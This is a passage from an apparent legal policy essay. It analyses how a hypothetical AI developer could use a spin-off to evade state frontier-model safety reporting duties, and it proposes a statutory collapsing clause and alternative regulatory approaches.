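If avoidance had to be the developer's sole purpose, the rule would apply to almost no one, since any developer can find one commercial reason for a spin-off. The Tenth Circuit (2026) could rely on Liberty Global's admission that three steps of its plan had no economic substance, but well-advised developers will not admit this. If avoidance had to be the main purpose, courts would have to rank motives, and the commercial ones would usually seem more important. The pension clause applies when avoidance is "a principal purpose", so courts do not have to rank motives.

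A legislature could also keep the duty in force based on the restructuring's effect alone, and consider purpose only when setting penalties. This approach has more appeal for safety duties than for taxes, because an unreported incident is equally dangerous whether Alder separated Birch to avoid reporting or to win customers. Some companies that did nothing wrong would have to comply, but only with duties Alder already had.

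The Canadian division of the burden of proof would work well here. The state would have to show, mostly from public documents, that a duty had ended and that the model was still in use. The developer, which has the board papers, would then have to show that there was no plan. To impose a penalty, the state should have to prove the purpose. That will often be difficult, because an attorney general has no equivalent of a routine tax audit and may depend on a whistleblower.

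### Who would owe the duty

The baseline is that the duty continues as if the steps had not occurred, but read literally, this leaves it with Alder, which can no longer test the model or see its records.

A court could instead treat the steps as one transfer from Alder to an outsider, but this would achieve little more. Alder would owe a transparency report only if the transfer was a deployment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's and New York's definitions of deployment both make an exception for developing or evaluating a model. Alder could argue that it gave Birch the model to develop further, and Birch did fine-tune it. Even if this argument failed, Alder would owe a single report in June, which would not oblige anyone to report an incident in September.

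The statute should therefore specify who performs the duty. The best candidate is whoever controls the model, and that party should have the same legal status as the original developer. Congress used this technique for pension plans when it provided that an owner who evades liability is still liable, "as if" it were the plan's sponsor. Birch would count as a large frontier developer from its first day because Alder was one.

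Alder should also remain responsible. Otherwise it could hand the model to a company without the staff or money to comply, much as Kerr-McGee left its cleanup obligations with Tronox. Continued responsibility would give Alder a reason to negotiate for access to Birch's safety records before the spin-off.

### Safe harbors and remedies

A safe harbor could make most transfers routine. Alder's responsibility would end if Birch accepted the duty in writing before the spin-off and showed the regulator that it had the staff, records and money to perform it. A written promise alone would not be enough, because Tronox had also agreed to take on its old liabilities. But checking a recipient's resources takes time, and a slow regulator could delay a deal.

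Some recipients will discover late that they have acquired duties. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute (Ball, 2025), would excuse developers that comply substantially and in good faith if they correct technical defects within 30 days of discovering them. A similar grace period would be fair to a recipient that did not know about the duty.

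State attorneys general are the natural enforcers because they already enforce the California and New York laws. New York's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, gives private parties no right to sue. It also lets a large frontier developer argue that someone else is responsible for a harm. After a spin-off, Alder and Birch could each blame the other, which is another reason to make them jointly responsible for the duty.

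Court orders would do more than penalties to restore the protection. A court could order Birch to publish the missing report, start reporting incidents, and disclose any that had occurred since the spin-off. If Birch had not yet released the model, the court could delay the release until Birch published the report.

### A model clause

These choices produce the following clause.

1. This section applies if one step, or several linked steps, would end or reduce a safety duty that a developer owed for a frontier model, or would have owed on releasing it, while the model remains in use.
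2. "The model" includes any version that a person fine-tunes or distills from it. It also includes any frontier model trained by a team, and with computing resources, that the developer transferred.
3. Steps are linked if they belonged to one plan. If they occurred within 24 months of each other, the developer must prove that they did not.
4. The duty continues as if the steps had not occurred, including for any test of size. Whoever controls the model must perform it, and the original developer is jointly responsible.
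5. A person who breaches a continued duty before receiving notice from the regulator owes a penalty only if that person knew that avoiding a safety duty was a principal purpose of a step.
6. The original developer's responsibility ends if the recipient, before taking control of the model, accepts the duty in writing and shows the regulator that it can perform it.

Paragraph 1 covers single steps so that a developer cannot escape its safety duties by selling the model outright. Paragraph 5 takes its knowledge requirement from HBE Leasing but limits it to actual knowledge, because the paragraph imposes a penalty.

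### Alder and Birch under the clause

The clause can be tested on three versions of Alder's restructuring.

- **Planned round trip.** In January 2027, Alder's directors approve a presentation that sets out the transfer, the spin-off, the release and the re-merger. It lists the missing risk report as a benefit. Nobody signs an agreement to merge again.
- **Commercial separation.** Alder's directors plan the transfer and the spin-off because several large customers compete with Alder and refuse to buy from its subsidiary. Nobody plans a re-merger, but Birch runs short of money in 2028 and Alder rescues it.
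- **One-way spin-off.** The January presentation ends with the release and again lists the missing report as a benefit. Birch stays independent.

As it could under current law, Alder would argue that neither the transfer nor the spin-off was a deployment, so no single step ended its duty to publish a report. If a court agreed, the result would depend on how the statute links steps. The table shows which steps a court would join under each alternative for paragraph 3, namely the three tests and the presumption.

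| | Planned round trip | Commercial separation | One-way spin-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | None | None | None |
| Interdependence | Transfer and spin-off, unless the subsidiary had a use of its own | Transfer and spin-off | Transfer and spin-off, unless the subsidiary had a use of its own |
| End result | All steps | Transfer and spin-off | Transfer and spin-off |
| 24-month presumption | All steps | Transfer and spin-off; Alder can disprove a link to the re-merger | Transfer and spin-off |

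Under the binding commitment test, the duty lapses in every version, because on March 1 Alder had not promised anyone a spin-off. Oddly, the interdependence test clearly covers the commercial separation, since a subsidiary alone would not have won over the reluctant customers, but a developer that wanted to avoid the report might escape the test by saying that the subsidiary protected it from lawsuits. Even if the round trip was planned, the test does not join the re-merger to the earlier steps, because by then the spin-off had already avoided the report and Alder's shareholders still owned Birch.

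In all three versions, the end result test and the presumption treat the transfer and the spin-off as one transaction because Alder's directors planned them together, which is enough for the clause to apply. Birch must publish a transparency report and summaries of its risk assessments by July 1, 2027, follow a safety framework, and report incidents. Birch counts as large because Alder earned $4 billion in 2026. The duty survives a re-merger, though a different company then performs it.

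Purpose affects only the penalties. The January presentation is good evidence that Alder knew avoiding the report was a principal purpose of both the planned round trip and the one-way spin-off. If a court agreed, Alder could owe penalties for breaches from July 1 onward. In the commercial separation, neither company would owe penalties for breaches before the regulator notified it.

### Ordinary restructurings and fair notice

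Companies could object that the clause makes every spin-off and sale riskier. A buyer who does not know whether old duties come with a model may offer less for it or look elsewhere. The safe harbor answers much of this objection, especially because few companies are involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so a regulator could examine each transfer.

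The safe harbor does not help a buyer who wants the model without the duties, so the clause would prevent some sales to such buyers. This is a real drawback, but it follows from keeping the duties in force, and a vaguer rule would not reduce it.

Penalties raise a separate problem of fair notice. Judge Eid complained about a "blank check" even in tax law, where lawyers had ninety years of cases to consult, and an AI developer would have none. The tax penalty for a transaction without economic substance also applies to taxpayers who acted in good faith, which would be hard to justify for a new rule.

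To deal with this, the clause lets the regulator require compliance at once but limits penalties for earlier breaches to people who knew about the purpose. A developer that successfully conceals its purpose could therefore go without complying, and without penalty, until the regulator writes to it. That period should be short if the regulator knows about the transfer, because a letter is quick and easy to send.

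### No tax saving to measure

A safety duty has no equivalent to the tax a taxpayer would have owed without the disputed steps. A tax authority can calculate that amount, which shows how much the taxpayer gained from the steps and is evidence of why she took them.

This matters less for deciding whether the clause applies. A court can list the duties that applied to a model before the restructuring and compare them with those that apply afterward, because a duty to publish a report either exists or does not. Whether a duty has been "reduced" is harder to judge, because developers may lawfully revise their own frameworks. "Reduce" should therefore refer to a change in what the law requires, such as fewer reports or a longer deadline, and not to whether Birch's framework is weaker than Alder's.

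The lack of a figure is a bigger problem for proving purpose. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models. Alder could argue that nobody would reorganize a company worth billions to save that much. The argument is persuasive if avoiding compliance costs is the only motive, but a developer may have more to gain from hiding an alarming test result or releasing a model earlier. Internal messages about the release date would then be better evidence than any estimate of the savings.

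The rule also needs a way to set penalties. A legislature could base them on the revenue that the model earned while nobody performed the duty. Birch earned $450 million in the second half of 2027, so a 5 percent penalty for those six months would be $22.5 million. California's current maximum is $1 million per violation. Revenue is a rough measure of how much danger people faced, but basing penalties on it would at least make it more expensive to leave a duty unperformed while the model earns a lot.

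### Harm before a court looks back

Courts apply the step-transaction doctrine after the transactions have taken place. Kerr-McGee spun off Tronox in 2006, and Anadarko agreed to pay for the consequences in 2014. The money could still fund cleanup, but a warning about a dangerous model would be worthless if it came eight years late.

The clause would reduce this delay because the duty would continue without a court order. Birch would have to publish its report by July 1, 2027, even if nobody had sued, and its lawyers would have to tell it so. A company determined to avoid the duty could still ignore the clause and wait for a lawsuit.

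Earlier notice would help more, and New York's disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must renew when a model changes owners, could provide it. The text published by Public.Law also requires privately held developers to list current owners of at least 5 percent and people who held such a stake in the preceding five years. This would make it easier to see that the same people held stakes in both companies in a restructuring. If the state required developers to renew the statement 60 days before a transfer and name the recipient, the regulator could send a warning letter before the deal closed, as the FTC did when Novo Nordisk tried to buy Metsera.

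Even advance notice has limits. If Birch published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, no later order could retrieve all the copies. For such a release, a duty to assess the model first is far more valuable than any rule about restructurings.

### Respect for corporate separateness

Alder and Birch are separate companies, and American courts are reluctant to ignore that separation unless a legislature tells them to. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc.* (2025) is a recent example. Dewberry Group infringed a trademark while providing services to about 30 property companies with the same owner. It charged them below-market fees and reported losses for decades, while the property companies earned tens of millions of dollars. The lower courts treated Dewberry Group and the property companies as a single company and awarded the trademark's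 owner nearly $43 million.

The Supreme Court unanimously vacated the award because the trademark statute allowed recovery of the "defendant's profits", and the property companies were not defendants. Justice Kagan accepted that it was reasonable to worry about companies shielding themselves from penalties. But the trademark's owner had not tried to pierce the corporate veil, which means persuading a court to disregard a company's separateness, usually because someone used that separateness to commit fraud. *Corporate Shells and Legal Loopholes* (Crouch, 2025) warned that the decision could show companies how to limit their trademark liability.

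Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote separately that courts need not ignore economic reality. She cited tax cases in which people remained taxable on income they had assigned to someone else in advance. She suggested that a court could similarly use the below-market fees as evidence of what Dewberry Group itself had really earned. Her approach treats the companies as separate but lets a court question their accounts. It would not help much with Birch, where the question is who owes a duty, not how much money a known defendant made.

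Some legislatures have gone further to protect separateness. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 277 (SB 10)* (2024) overruled a 1991 appeals court decision that had let judges treat affiliated companies as one based on a list of factors. Under the Act, a court may treat two businesses as one only on grounds that would also justify treating a business and a human owner as one. The Act lists nine circumstances that are not enough by themselves, including common control, shared directors or employees, shared offices, centralized accounting, and one company getting all its business from the other.

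A Louisiana court therefore could not hold Alder responsible for Birch merely because the two shared owners and staff. But the Act does not affect any law or administrative rule that "permits or requires" a group of companies to be consolidated or disregarded for that law's own purposes. An AI safety statute with an express collapsing clause could use this exception. *Dewberry* also supports making the clause express, because the Court relied on the ordinary meaning of the statute's words and found nothing in them that extended to affiliates. Neither authority prevents a legislature from writing a collapsing rule, but both make it risky to rely on judges to create one.

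The model clause also interferes less with corporate separateness than the award in *Dewberry* did. Birch remains a separate company and performs the duty in its own name. Alder is responsible because it had the duty first, not because it shares owners with Birch. Neither company becomes liable for the other's unrelated debts.

In *Corporate Family Matters*, Chatman (2021) proposes a similar compromise for corporate disclosure. She argues that American corporate law has no general scheme for groups of companies, although groups dominate the economy. The concert company Live Nation, for instance, consisted of 739 entities. Chatman would treat companies as a "family" if they shared ownership or management and one operated to promote the parent's or the owners' business interests. They would have to disclose information as a family but remain separate legal persons.

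That approach would suit AI transparency reports, which are also a form of disclosure. Alder and Birch would probably meet the ownership condition on the day of the spin-off, when the same people held shares in both. The condition would become harder to meet as those people sold their shares, so it would be least reliable when the companies stayed separate for a long time.

### Regulating large developers as entities

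Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as entities, which would avoid many disputes about models. A safety law would apply to a company based on its spending rather than the computing power it used to train a particular model. Their sample definition covers anyone that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

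One reason they give is that computing power is a poor measure of danger: OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Another is that some risks come from the company rather than from any one model. For example, a developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or run a harmless-looking model alongside another that makes it dangerous. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

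Entity-based regulation would solve one of the problems in Alder's case. When Birch merges back, Alder can argue under current law that it owes no transparency report because the model is no longer new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers instead regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in the models they train, store or deploy. Alder would have to include Birch's model in its next disclosure after the re-merger, however long customers had been using it.

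The year before the re-merger is a harder case. If Birch spends $200 million a year on research, it falls far below the $1 billion threshold and would owe no safety duties while independent.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that a developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. They reply that the law already has tools to deal with this, including veil piercing, the consolidation of related companies in bankruptcy, and tests in labor and banking law for companies under common control. They add that evasion would be easy to spot because the industry has so few firms.

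Their reply is convincing for a developer that splits its research among subsidiaries it still controls. It is much weaker for Alder, which has no controlling shareholder and gives up control of Birch in the spin-off, after which common-control tests no longer apply. Veil piercing usually requires some abuse of the corporate form, and *Dewberry* shows that courts will not assume it. The state could easily see what Alder had done but have no rule against it.

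Ball's later draft statute only partly closes the gap. Its definition of a developer includes a company that sets the goals for training or fine-tuning and directs a model's release, which would cover Birch. Two companies are affiliates if one owns 25 percent of the other's votes, can appoint most of its board, or otherwise has a controlling influence over it. The duty to publish a safety framework applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the preceding 36 months, together with affiliates under common control.

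The three-year period makes a sudden drop in spending less useful for avoiding the duties. But Birch has existed for only a few months when it releases the model, and the draft does not specify whether spending by a former affiliate still counts. If that spending does not count, Birch remains below the threshold. A better test would add up everything anyone had spent developing the model, so that earlier spending would still count after the model changed owners.

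Ball and Ramakrishnan think a more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they concede that they have no very good answer to it. Birch raises a version of this problem earlier, because a small company can acquire a frontier model without ever spending enough to build one.

### Duties that bind whoever controls the model

A legislature could address Birch more directly by imposing the duties on anyone who controls a frontier model and decides whether to release it. Birch would then owe a transparency report because it released the model in July 2027. The state would not have to prove a plan, a purpose, or any connection with Alder, and the result would be the same for an outright sale as for a spin-off. New York's original transfer clause worked much like this until the legislature replaced the Act.

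If "control" meant only having a copy, everyone who downloaded a freely available model would have to produce a risk report. To avoid this, the rule could apply only to a person who offers the model to the public and either acquired it before its first release or bought the exclusive right to run it. Ordinary customers would then have no duties under the rule. The statute also could not exempt every company with low revenue, because Birch would then escape the heavier duties again.

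The buyer may also know too little about the model's training to assess the model properly. The seller should therefore have to provide its test results and technical records, as Article 25 of the EU AI Act ordinarily requires when responsibility for a high-risk system passes to a new provider.

The table compares the three approaches, assuming that the rule based on control has no revenue test.

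| | Collapsing rule | Duty on whoever controls the model | Duty on large developers as entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A duty ended while the model stayed in use | Birch controls and releases the model | Birch and its affiliates exceed the spending threshold |
| Does Birch owe a report in July 2027? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Outright sale to a small company | Duty continues | Duty continues | Duty ends for that model |
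| Main weakness | Disputes over which steps belong together | Could reach too many holders | Misses small companies with powerful models |

A duty based on control is the simplest remedy for Alder's restructuring, and a legislature would do well to start there. But Alder could still plan around it by keeping the model's weights, licensing one company to choose the customers and another to run the computers, and arranging the contracts so that no company clearly controlled the model. A collapsing rule would let a court consider those contracts together. If the rule applied only to such cases, it could require proof that avoiding the duty was a principal purpose, and most companies would never have to think about it.

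New York could conveniently consider both changes through the annual reports that the office administering the RAISE Act must send to the governor and legislative leaders from January 2028. The New York State Senate text requires those reports to include any recommended updates to the law. When the reports begin, the office will have a year of disclosure statements showing whether developers have begun to transfer their models.
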